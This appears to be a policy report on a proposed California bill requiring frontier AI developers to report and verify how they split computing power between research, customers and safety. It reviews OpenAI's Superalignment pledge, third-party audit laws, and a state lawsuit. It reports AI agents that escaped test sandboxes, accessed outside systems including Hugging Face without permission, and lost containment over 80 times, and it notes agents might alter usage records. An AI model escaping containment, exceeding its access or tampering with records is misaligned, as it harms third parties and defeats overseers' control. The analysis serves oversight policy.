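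Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

The complaint's heading cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people when it claimed to test its models in secure environments under constant oversight. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares, such as pollution or a blocked road. The alleged nuisance here is testing that puts other people's computers at risk. His office's announcement of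 the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

These older laws let Bonta seek more than fines like SB 53's. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted only the 80 or so losses of control, the penalties for both defendants would total about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement, or every customer each statement reached. The court orders could still matter more to OpenAI than the money, because it is trying to release models quickly.

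OpenAI has acknowledged much of what happened. The dispute is mostly about what the company knew beforehand and what it told people.

| Subject | OpenAI's account | Bonta's further allegations |
|---|---|---|
| The escape | Models got past the controls meant to isolate them | OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and that the test environment had flaws |
| Detection | OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, according to the complaint | It ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks |
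| Other incidents | It lost control more than 80 times, according to the complaint | It refused to give investigators full details |
| Safety practices | It is adding isolation, monitoring and limits on internet access | It broke its own internal policies and misled the public |

Bonta's office makes these allegations "on information and belief", the usual legal wording for claims that a plaintiff thinks are true but has yet to prove. Internal messages and system logs could show whether staff saw the warning signs. It will be harder to prove that the attack resulted from a culture that put growth ahead of safety, since companies make many decisions for mixed reasons.

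Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The company answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to the complaint passages in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). Companies often dispute how much a subpoena entitles the state to see, so a thin response does not by itself show bad faith, but it does show that the state can learn little quickly when it can only demand documents after the event.

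OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that since the breach, OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said the company would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

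Some evidence supports the claim that the problem is common. Johnson reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. This helps OpenAI more against the charge that it was unusually careless than against the charge that it misled people, because its rivals' practices are mostly irrelevant to whether it promised constant oversight and didn't provide it.

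In the complaint, Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring and the company's research report from the following month, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. He argues that OpenAI should have foreseen this cyberattack, noting that the company has warned about AI-powered ones for nearly a decade. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. Required reports would reduce that temptation, because a company could not avoid legal trouble by keeping quiet.

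Like Bonta, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is suing OpenAI over the breach. It filed its case under California's computer-access law on 29 September, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI called this lawsuit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious. On 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, suggested at a hearing in Washington that developers should pay for any damage their systems cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify.

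### What monthly computing reports would have shown

Monthly reports on computing power would almost certainly not have revealed the breach, because it used so little. If 700 agents ran for 60 hours and each kept one chip fully busy, they would have used 42,000 chip-hours. Tamarack, the hypothetical company with 500,000 chips, has 372 million chip-hours available in a 31-day month, so the attack would account for about 0.01% of its total. Even 80 such attacks in one month would account for less than 1%.

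The July figures would also have arrived too late, because they would have come out in August at the earliest and OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July. Figures for June, when the agents may already have been escaping, might have come out in time, but a monthly total would not have revealed an escape.

OpenAI could also reasonably have counted the test as risk mitigation, which is a more awkward problem for the bill. Developers test models for hacking ability to learn how dangerous they are before release, and often remove safeguards first to see what the models can do without them. Bonta's complaint criticises OpenAI for leaving out safeguards, but a test with all of them in place would reveal less about the danger. In a plain three-part report, counting the chips that ran the attack on Hugging Face as risk mitigation could have made OpenAI look more committed to safety.

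A minimum share for risk mitigation could make this worse. A developer that needed to raise its share quickly might run more tests of dangerous abilities, which are easy to scale up, without improving the sandbox they run in. Good containment depends on careful engineering and on people responding to alerts, neither of which requires many chips.

The reports would be more useful if they divided risk mitigation into smaller categories, such as monitoring. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another, which takes computing power. If a company doubled its testing of dangerous models but used no more computing power to monitor them, an evaluator would have reason to ask how it was monitoring the extra tests. This gap would not prove that a model had escaped, but the question would be directly relevant to Bonta's claim that OpenAI failed to monitor its experiments.

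Bonta alleges that the agents misused other people's computing resources. That activity would not appear in a developer's report, which would cover only the developer's own resources. An agent with administrator-level access might also be able to alter the records the report depends on. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's agents did this, but evaluators would need to check usage against something the models cannot change, such as separate measurements of the chips' electricity use.

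A court could have learned more about OpenAI's priorities from the reports. Bonta alleges that the company put rapid development ahead of safety, and OpenAI says that it takes the problem seriously. A year of verified figures could show whether risk mitigation kept pace with research as the models became more capable. A low share of computing power for safety would not prove negligence, since some safety work needs few chips, but the figures would give both sides firmer evidence than public statements.

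CalOES would have learned much more from a broader definition of a critical safety incident than from the computing figures. If SB 53 had covered any loss of control in which a model entered an outside computer system without permission, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach by early August. That report would have added little, because the company had already announced the breach. But if any of the 50 or more incidents that OpenAI had not made public were similar, CalOES could have learned about them within 15 days of their discovery, rather than through an investigation by the attorney general. None of the accounts of the bill mentions a change to SB 53's definition.

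## A required share of computing power for safety

Under Becker's bill, CalOES could require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to risk mitigation. OpenAI voluntarily made a similar promise in July 2023. The team that the promise was meant to support got very little of the computing power and lasted about ten months. OpenAI also worded the promise so loosely that outsiders would have struggled to prove a breach.

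### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to finding ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The computing power would be spread over four years, the period in which the new Superalignment team aimed to solve the core technical problems. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment.

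The words "to date" tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. OpenAI's spending on computing power has been growing about threefold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. If its computing power grew at the same rate, a fifth of the original amount would soon be a small part of the total.

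The promise may have meant even less than that. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team, who said OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20% each year or 5% a year for four years. The table shows what each reading would have amounted to.

| Year of the promise | OpenAI's total (units) | Share if the team got 20 units a year | Share if it got 5 units a year |
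|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Third | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All four | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% |

The same person mentioned a third possibility, in which the team got 1% or 2% for three years and most of the computing power in the fourth.

It was also unclear whose work would count. OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have counted research done elsewhere in the company. But it described the new team's work as being in addition to its existing safety work on products such as ChatGPT, which suggests the existing work should not have counted.

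Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the July 2023 amount. The team's chips came out of the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity between budgets. The team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. According to Tech Brew, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later reported in the New Yorker that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. That share is below both first-year readings in the table but fits the third reading.

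Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause. Five said access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. Either way, the team had to persuade executives to provide the chips, because it had no way to claim them under the public promise.

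Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development.

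As Holmes argued in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the reorganisation had some merit, though critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may find it easier to influence it, but the computing power they use is harder to count. A legal minimum would give companies a reason to keep safety work in separate teams, where an evaluator can easily see it, even if it would do more good elsewhere.

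The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that most of the computing power is not yet due. A law could avoid this by specifying the total from which the share is calculated, the period it covers and the work that counts. Becker's monthly reports would help with the period, since they would show if a developer was putting off most of its safety work until a fourth year.

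### Proposals for a fixed share

Days after Leike resigned, the journal *Science* published a call for a much larger commitment, in a paper that had first appeared in autumn 2023. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, urged major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. Bengio and Hinton are two of the most prominent researchers in the field. The paper cited estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

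A third of a budget is a different target from a third of a company's chips, because a budget also pays for salaries. Bengio and colleagues also defined the work broadly, to include making models honest and reliable, understanding how they work inside, testing them for dangerous abilities, reducing bias, and helping society defend itself against AI-enabled attacks. A developer could do much of this without making its own models less likely to escape its control, so Becker's risk mitigation category might be narrower.

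Proposals in 2026 put more emphasis on computing power. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested that companies initially spend at least around 5% of their computing power on safety research, with the minimum later rising to around 25%. Companies would also use at least 70% to serve outside customers, so the higher safety minimum would leave at most about 5% for building more capable models. Most of the slowdown would come from the customer minimum, while the safety minimum would ensure that some of the computing power diverted from development went to research on the risks.

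*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a pseudonymous forum post by ptd (2026), would tie the requirement to how capable models are. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for comparing models, and ptd puts GPT-6 Astra at 169. The post's 25% figure is based partly on nuclear plants, which often spend 20% to 30% of their capital costs on safety. This comparison only weakly supports a quota, because nuclear operators' safety spending is largely the cost of meeting safety standards, and AI does not yet have comparable standards.

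| Proposal | Share for safety | Share of what | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise, 2023 | 20% | Computing power secured by July 2023 | Over four years |
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third | AI research and development budgets | At once |
| AI Futures Project | About 5%, rising to 25% | All computing power | Rises once the rules work well |
| ptd | 25%, then more | Computing power | By a set capability score |
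| Becker, October 2026 | A set share | Research | Not specified |
| Becker's bill, December 2026 | Chosen by CalOES | All computing power | After certain findings |

### What developers spend now

The clearest recent figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development led by AI took about 12%.

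Those figures cover one week at one company, Anthropic, which assigned the labels itself. It did so on a best-effort basis, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a paper by an economist at Texas A&M University. Anthropic says in its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it plans its computing power as a single pool and does not assess it "by individual workload". A monthly report would therefore require records that even Anthropic, which has the best public figure, does not seem to keep routinely.

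The 6% is a share of research and development, so safety's share of Anthropic's total computing power is lower. Gan reports from the registration statement that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026. If paying customers accounted for the full 27% and everything else went to research and development, safety's share would be about 4.4% of the total. It would be lower if free users took a sizeable part. This estimate is rough because it combines six months of spending with one week of chip use.

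According to outside estimates that Gan cites, about three quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing power went to research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, but the estimates do not list safety separately.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried counting publications instead. It collected the titles of each company's research, used an AI model to estimate how likely each was to be about safety, and tracked the share over time. The results are hard to compare between companies because the data for Google DeepMind came from an index of papers, while the data for OpenAI and Anthropic came from their websites. Counting titles also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project, and leaves out unpublished work.

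Anthropic wants such figures to be published more widely. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures of AI development: how computing power is allocated, how much research AI does, and how well people oversee AI agents. Becker's bill would make a version of the computing power measure compulsory.

### Why the denominator matters

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power. It uses 50 to serve customers, 45 to build more capable models and 5 to reduce risk. Safety work uses 5% of the total but 10% of the computing power for research. The developer then relabels 4 units of capability work as safety work, without changing what any chip does.

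| | Before relabelling | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50 units | 50 units |
| Building capabilities | 45 units | 41 units |
| Reducing risk | 5 units | 9 units |
| Safety as a share of the total | 5% | 9% |
| Safety as a share of research | 10% | 18% |

A 10% minimum would have no effect on this company if the law measured it against research computing. If the law measured it against total computing, the company would have to double its safety work or relabel one more unit than it already has.

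If the minimum is a share of total computing power, a successful product launch could put a developer below it. For example, if the company bought 50 more units of chips to serve customers, safety would fall from 5% to 3.3% of the total even though its research had not changed. Averaging the figures over several months would give it time to adjust, but a company whose customer business kept growing would have to keep adding safety work. That is reasonable if wider use brings more risk, but harder to justify if the main danger is in the research.

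A minimum share slows development only if some of the extra safety chips come from capability work. The company in the example could raise safety from 5 to 10 units by taking the extra 5 from customers, and still build its next model just as quickly. Gan models this choice in a scenario where AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. Both figures are assumptions taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, so the results are useful mainly for comparing policies.

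In Gan's model, the developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Raising safety's share to 14.8% by taking only from the customer share cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7% without any delay. Taking a similar amount from capability research instead cuts it to 54.8% but delays the final stage by just over a month. Which option hurts customers less depends partly on how soon they would benefit from the chips freed when that research is finished. Gan concludes that Anthropic should take the chips from capability research, because so much of its computing power already goes to uses other than paying customers.

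Timing has a larger effect in the model. If the developer starts with about 26% in safety and drops back to 5% about a third of the way through, the chance of catastrophe falls to 52.1%, at the same cost to customers as a constant 14.8%. Early research helps more because its results protect against everything that comes later. This counts against the timing in Becker's bill, under which CalOES could set a minimum only after finding that AI was advancing at a worrying pace. The AI Futures Project would also start with a low minimum, because regulators need time to learn whether the rules produce useful research. A trial period before AI can automate coding would fit both arguments.

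### Do chips limit safety research?

Safety researchers may need good ideas and more colleagues before they need more chips. Anthropic said that safety research usually takes less computing power than training frontier models, so safety's share of computing power does not measure the company's total safety effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. A large quota could leave a small team trying to use up computing power it doesn't need.

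By contrast, the Superalignment team had dozens of researchers but too few chips to run the experiments it wanted. This is only one team's experience, but it shows that a shortage of computing power can hold back safety research at a well-funded company.

A shortage of either researchers or chips probably limits how much the other helps. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which AI research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling computing power with the same researchers would raise output by about 37%, while doubling both would double it. The formula describes progress in AI software generally, and safety research may depend less on chips. Gan assumes that computing power has a weaker effect on safety research, partly because companies learn some things without dedicated computing power, such as by studying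 models already in use. In Gan's model, doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth. Either way, a minimum share would probably produce some progress, though proportionally much less than the increase in chips.

The objection is also weaker than it was in 2023, because AI models can now do some of the research work. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If Claude can do a similar share of safety research, a safety team with more chips can run more copies of Claude as well as more experiments. People still have to choose the questions and judge the answers, which may become the main limit.

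AI Futures Project proposes letting companies that are short of safety researchers meet the minimum by donating computing power to outside safety nonprofits. Outside researchers often cannot afford large experiments. But they would also need access to the most capable models to study them.

### Spending on safety and being safe

A developer can use a lot of computing power on real safety work without making its models safer. It can also make them safer in ways that do not count toward the required share. If a company switches to a training method that needs far more computing power but produces models that people can monitor more easily, its reported safety share could fall, because the extra computing power goes to training the next model. Deciding not to deploy a model that misbehaves in testing also adds nothing to the share, because it uses no computing power.

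The AI Futures Project accepts this criticism and would eventually prefer to limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to disaster, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. This limit would reward anything that reduces risk, including a slower training method. But the estimates would be subjective, companies would press assessors for low numbers, and a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. A minimum share of computing power is cruder, but it is the same for every company.

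### Work that is both safety and capability

A lot of research improves both safety and capability. OpenAI's Superalignment plan, for example, was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. A system that could do alignment research at that level could probably do other AI research too. Under Becker's bill, the same project might both count towards the minimum for risk mitigation and fall under the limits on using AI to automate AI research.

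Altman has been vague about where safety work ends. He told the New Yorker that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. A law that counted safety-adjacent work could count most of what a developer does to make its products reliable.

This overlap also affects how large a minimum should be. The AI Futures Project's modelling assumes that a 25% safety share would advance capabilities about as much as spending another 5% of computing power on capability research. Its proposal leaves only 5% for that research, so the safety share would double the effective amount.

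Gan tests what happens when a regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. If safety work does not advance capabilities, the best fixed rule raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with a fully informed choice. If safety work might advance capabilities, the increase can reach 5.9 points. This is because safety work that also advances capabilities delays progress less and costs customers less, so an informed regulator would require more of it. CalOES would therefore benefit from measuring how much safety work advances capabilities before setting the shares, even if it could not yet measure how much safety the research produces.

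*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) defines capability work rather than safety work. Companies would log each job with details such as the user, the model and the number of chip-hours, and then sort the work into capabilities and everything else. In the paper's example disclosures, capability research falls from 66% of computing power to 20% under a slowdown, with 51% serving customers. With a limit on capability work, a regulator would not have to decide whether a job was good safety research. Companies would still have a reason to move borderline jobs out of the restricted category, so the rule would still need a definition, mainly of capability work rather than safety research.

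### Relabelling, and what a crude minimum could still do

A developer that falls short of its minimum can relabel other projects as safety work much more easily than it can change what its chips are used for. It knows far more about each experiment than a regulator does, and it could often defend the new label honestly. Researchers might also describe ordinary projects in safety terms to get access to chips, even if no one plans to mislead the state.

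AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to publish the code and results from any work that counts towards the minimum. A company that used this computing power for capability research would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The regulator would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose.

Publication might lead companies to keep their best models and production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to the riskiest systems. Some results are also dangerous to publish, such as working hacking methods that a model found during a test. The AI Futures Project allows exceptions, with outside auditors deciding on individual requests. Companies could use each exception to hide capability work, so the auditors would need to see the full records.

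The AI Futures Project chose the proposed starting point of around 5% to be low enough that the rule would do little harm even if companies used all of that computing power for capabilities. The rule would also change little at first for a company like Anthropic, which may already devote close to 5% of its total computing power to safety, though it could require more of developers that devote less.

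A higher minimum would still increase safety work if a company cheated on only part of it. Suppose CalOES requires 10 units from the developer that now uses 5 of its 100 for safety. If the company relabels 3 units of capability work as safety and moves 2 units into new safety research, it reports 10% but actually uses 7%, which is still 40% more than before. The minimum would add no safety work only if the company could relabel all 5 missing units, and relabeling more units means more employees know that the figures are wrong.

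A minimum could also help safety researchers inside a company. The Superalignment team had to ask for chips every quarter and lost its strongest advocate after a boardroom dispute. With a legal minimum, executives could still refuse a particular experiment, but they would have to find other safety work for those chips or explain the shortfall to the state. Because competitors would face the same requirement, executives would have less reason to fear that giving chips to safety would put their company behind.

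## Independent checks on what developers report

Becker's bill relies on outside evaluators to catch a developer that relabels ordinary work as safety research. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that begin to regulate people who do this kind of checking. Senate Bill 813 lets the state recognise organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks. Assembly Bill 1405 sets rules for auditors who examine the systems companies use to comply with California law. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire these organisations or auditors.

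### Designated organizations under SB 813

Senator McNerney's SB 813 puts the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which includes the state's technology department, in charge of designating independent verification organizations. To qualify, an auditor needs "demonstrated expertise" in assessing an AI model's risks and choosing how to measure them, according to the final text on the bill-tracking service GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026).

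GovOps has until 1 January 2028 to develop its criteria and application requirements. Applicants must show their qualifications and describe the tests and methods they plan to use. GovOps must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. It must also write procedures for suspending an organization for reasons such as false statements, poor records or cybersecurity lapses. The law sets no date for the first designation, so California may still have no designated organizations well into 2028.

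The working groups that will advise GovOps on the criteria must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies will help choose the standards for their own assessors. A company may object to a test that favours a rival, but all of them benefit if assessments are cheap and undemanding.

A developer has little to gain from volunteering for an audit. If someone sues over harm from its model, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant to the case but does not settle it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill offered developers much more. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Dropping that presumption removed the strongest reason to volunteer,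 but also the risk that a lenient certifier would shield careless companies from lawsuits.

The final version of SB 813 that became law doesn't require a test at any stage, and its criteria concern the ability to assess a model "in operation". It is looser than the framework for testing frontier models before release that Albergotti (2026) described in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*.

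### Registered auditors under AB 1405

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with GovOps. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has set up for an AI model and needs in order to comply with state law.

To register, an auditor pays a fee and files information about its certifications, the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. GovOps publishes this information but does not have to test the auditor's competence. It must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Anyone can report misconduct, and GovOps can remove an auditor that breaks the rules or refer the case to the attorney general.

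AB 1405 requires auditors to describe in their reports any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, such as records the developer withheld. However, the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Becker's bill would need its own rule on who receives the report, because CalOES would use the verified figures to decide whether to limit a company's research.

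Auditors must also be independent. They cannot audit a company in which they have a financial interest or a system they helped design. Anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit cannot work on that audit within 12 months of leaving the company.

The rule on auditors going to work for companies they audited is weaker. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. An evaluator who approved a developer's figures could therefore join the company soon after finishing their part of the audit.

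Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy AB 1405's rules on independence and audit reports, which makes it easy for large accounting firms to enter AI auditing. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the bill's author, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, compared AI audits with financial audits, which she said reduce risks in capital markets.

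### Mandatory audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than California by making large frontier developers hire an auditor every year. Its law, SB 315, was enacted in July 2026 and, like California's SB 53, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls for compliance, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

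Illinois's law will give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in part, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law also has detailed requirements for screening conflicts of interest and publishing audit reports, and that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

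| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | Becker's bill, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders assess | Risks from AI systems and models | Systems needed to comply with state law | Compliance with the Illinois law | Monthly computing figures |
| Must developers hire an assessor? | No | No | Yes, every year | Verification required, but details unclear |
| Key date | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | Audits begin 1 January 2028 | None given |
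| Assessor paid by the company? | Allowed at market rates | Allowed if reasonable | Developer hires the auditor | Undecided |

If a developer promised to test every model before using it internally, an Illinois auditor could look for the test records. The auditor would not need to know what share of the company's chips did safety work, which is the question in Becker's bill. California should still learn something useful from the Illinois audits, because the auditors will be among the first outsiders with a legal right to see these companies' internal records.

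### Would Becker's bill use these organizations?

Becker's bill could use SB 813's organizations, auditors registered under AB 1405, or a separate group chosen by CalOES to check what developers report, but accounts of the bill do not specify which. Focal News uses the term "independent evaluators", which is not the term in either law.

Using SB 813's organizations would spare the state from creating another approval process, but they may not have the right skills, because GovOps will choose them for their ability to assess a model's risks. Checking a report on computing power is closer to bookkeeping and requires people who understand data centres, purchase contracts and records of computing jobs. Deciding whether an experiment counts as risk mitigation does require AI safety expertise, so the best evaluator might be an accounting firm working with a specialist safety group.

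Verification might also not be ready in time. If Becker's bill took effect on 1 January 2028, GovOps might finish its criteria for verification organizations only that day, and auditors would not have to register for another year. Legislators could delay verification until 2029 or let CalOES approve temporary evaluators. A delay would leave the state with unchecked figures for the first year, when companies would be setting up their categories.

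It is also unclear whether checking the monthly figures would count as a covered AI audit under AB 1405. To comply with state law, a company would need the system that records its chip use, which suggests that the check would count. But AB 1405 covers systems "implemented for an AI system or model", and a company-wide record of chip use is not clearly for any particular model. Becker's bill could settle this by stating that AB 1405's independence rules apply.

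A third approach appeared on the day Becker introduced the bill. Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the separate Assure Act would put outside auditors inside the companies and extend the state's rules to more developers and to model development. Resident auditors could watch how staff label jobs as the work happens, making it harder to revise the records before an inspection.

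### Counting the chips

An evaluator checking a monthly report must first find out how much computing power the company has. Purchase records, leases and data centre visits can show how many chips it owns, and invoices from cloud companies can show how many it rents. This is the part of the evaluator's job closest to existing practice, because accountants already check companies' physical assets and contracts.

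The total matters because a company can change its reported shares by leaving chips out. Tamarack, the hypothetical developer with 500,000 chips, used 340,000 of them for research in March, or 68%. Suppose it omitted 100,000 research chips in a rented data centre from its report. It would then report 240,000 research chips out of 400,000, or 60%, which is the limit CalOES set in the example. The company would still be breaking the cap, even if it had labelled every job in the report honestly.

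Chips also differ in speed, so the bill would need a common unit. Suppose half of Tamarack's chips are new and half are an older type that does a quarter as much work. If the company gives safety researchers 50,000 of the old chips, they have 10% of its chips but only 4% of its computing power. This concern is realistic, since OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly worked on the company's oldest hardware. Reporting the arithmetic operations each type of chip can perform would be better than reporting chip-hours, although it would still miss differences in memory and networking.

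### Matching jobs to chips

The evaluator must then work out what the chips were used for. Large computing clusters run software called a scheduler, which assigns chips to jobs and can record who started each job and how long it ran. Cloud companies depend on similar records to bill customers. The job logs that Dean and Larsen proposed would contain roughly the information an evaluator needs.

An evaluator can test the job records by comparing their total with the chips' capacity. Tamarack's chips could run for 372 million chip-hours in January. If its job records accounted for only 350 million, the other 22 million should have been idle time, repairs or maintenance. That gap would need an explanation, because it is almost three times the 7.6 million chip-hours of risk mitigation that remained after the evaluator's correction. Electricity readings could help show whether the chips were idle,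 because chips use much more power when busy.

Serving models is harder to account for than training them. The same chips may process requests from a customer and a company engineer in the same second, and the scheduler may record both as a single job. To separate them, the company would have to track how much text the model processed for customers and for its own staff. This is technically possible, but a developer that plans its computing power as a single pool, as Anthropic does, has had little reason to do it for every internal use.

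It is therefore normal to keep job records, but not to use them to give an outsider a complete account of a developer's computing power.

### Testing the labels

Finally, the evaluator must decide whether the jobs labelled as risk mitigation were labelled correctly. This is the least developed part of the process. Even the best public example, Anthropic's 6% figure for safety research, depends on the company's own labels.

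The evaluator would not have to examine every job. It could draw jobs at random, with each job's chance of being drawn proportional to the chip-hours it used. If 5% of the chip-hours in the safety category were mislabelled, 60 draws would have about a 95% chance of including at least one mislabelled job (1 − 0.95^60). In Tamarack's case, 11 million of the 18.6 million chip-hours (59%) were mislabelled, so five draws would have about a 99% chance of including a mislabelled job.

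Measuring the extent of mislabelling takes more work than detecting it. To estimate Tamarack's mislabelled share to within about five percentage points, the evaluator would need to check around 370 draws. It would also have to sample jobs labelled as serving customers, since a developer could hide automated research under that label.

All of this assumes that the evaluator can recognise a wrong label. A job record might show that an engineer trained a model for 10,000 chip-hours, but not why. The evaluator could read the experiment's plan, look at the code and interview the engineer, but an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would still be hard to classify. Sampling more jobs wouldn't help, because two competent evaluators could disagree about the same job. CalOES could publish worked examples of borderline cases and update them as disputes arose, so that evaluators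 at different companies reached the same answers.

### Protecting trade secrets

A rival who saw detailed job records could learn which methods a developer was trying, how large its next model would be and when training was due to finish. Even the public totals might reveal some of a developer's plans, since a jump in research computing could mean that a big training run had started.

The public does not need the job records, and the bill as reported would require developers to publish only how they divide their computing power. Evaluators could inspect the records on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions. Illinois has already accepted that an auditor may need to see material that is not made public.

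An early version of California's AB 1405 allowed auditors to disclose a client's confidential information only in certain circumstances, such as under subpoena. The final law does not include those limits, though GovOps can adopt further standards of professional conduct. Becker's bill could restore those limits and add penalties for leaks, which would address a reasonable objection with little loss of oversight.

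OpenAI's position suggests that the leading companies will accept some outside access on the right terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 813, AB 1405 and the Illinois law, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments and set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Until then, he said, California could help to set the rules. Both companies have therefore supported mandatory audits, but supporting annual audits in Illinois does not commit them to the monthly checks in Becker's bill.

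### Cost and scarce expertise

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach gives some idea of what a detailed outside investigation costs. The nonprofit used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, according to TNW (2026). The work took six days instead of the planned two. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages between them.

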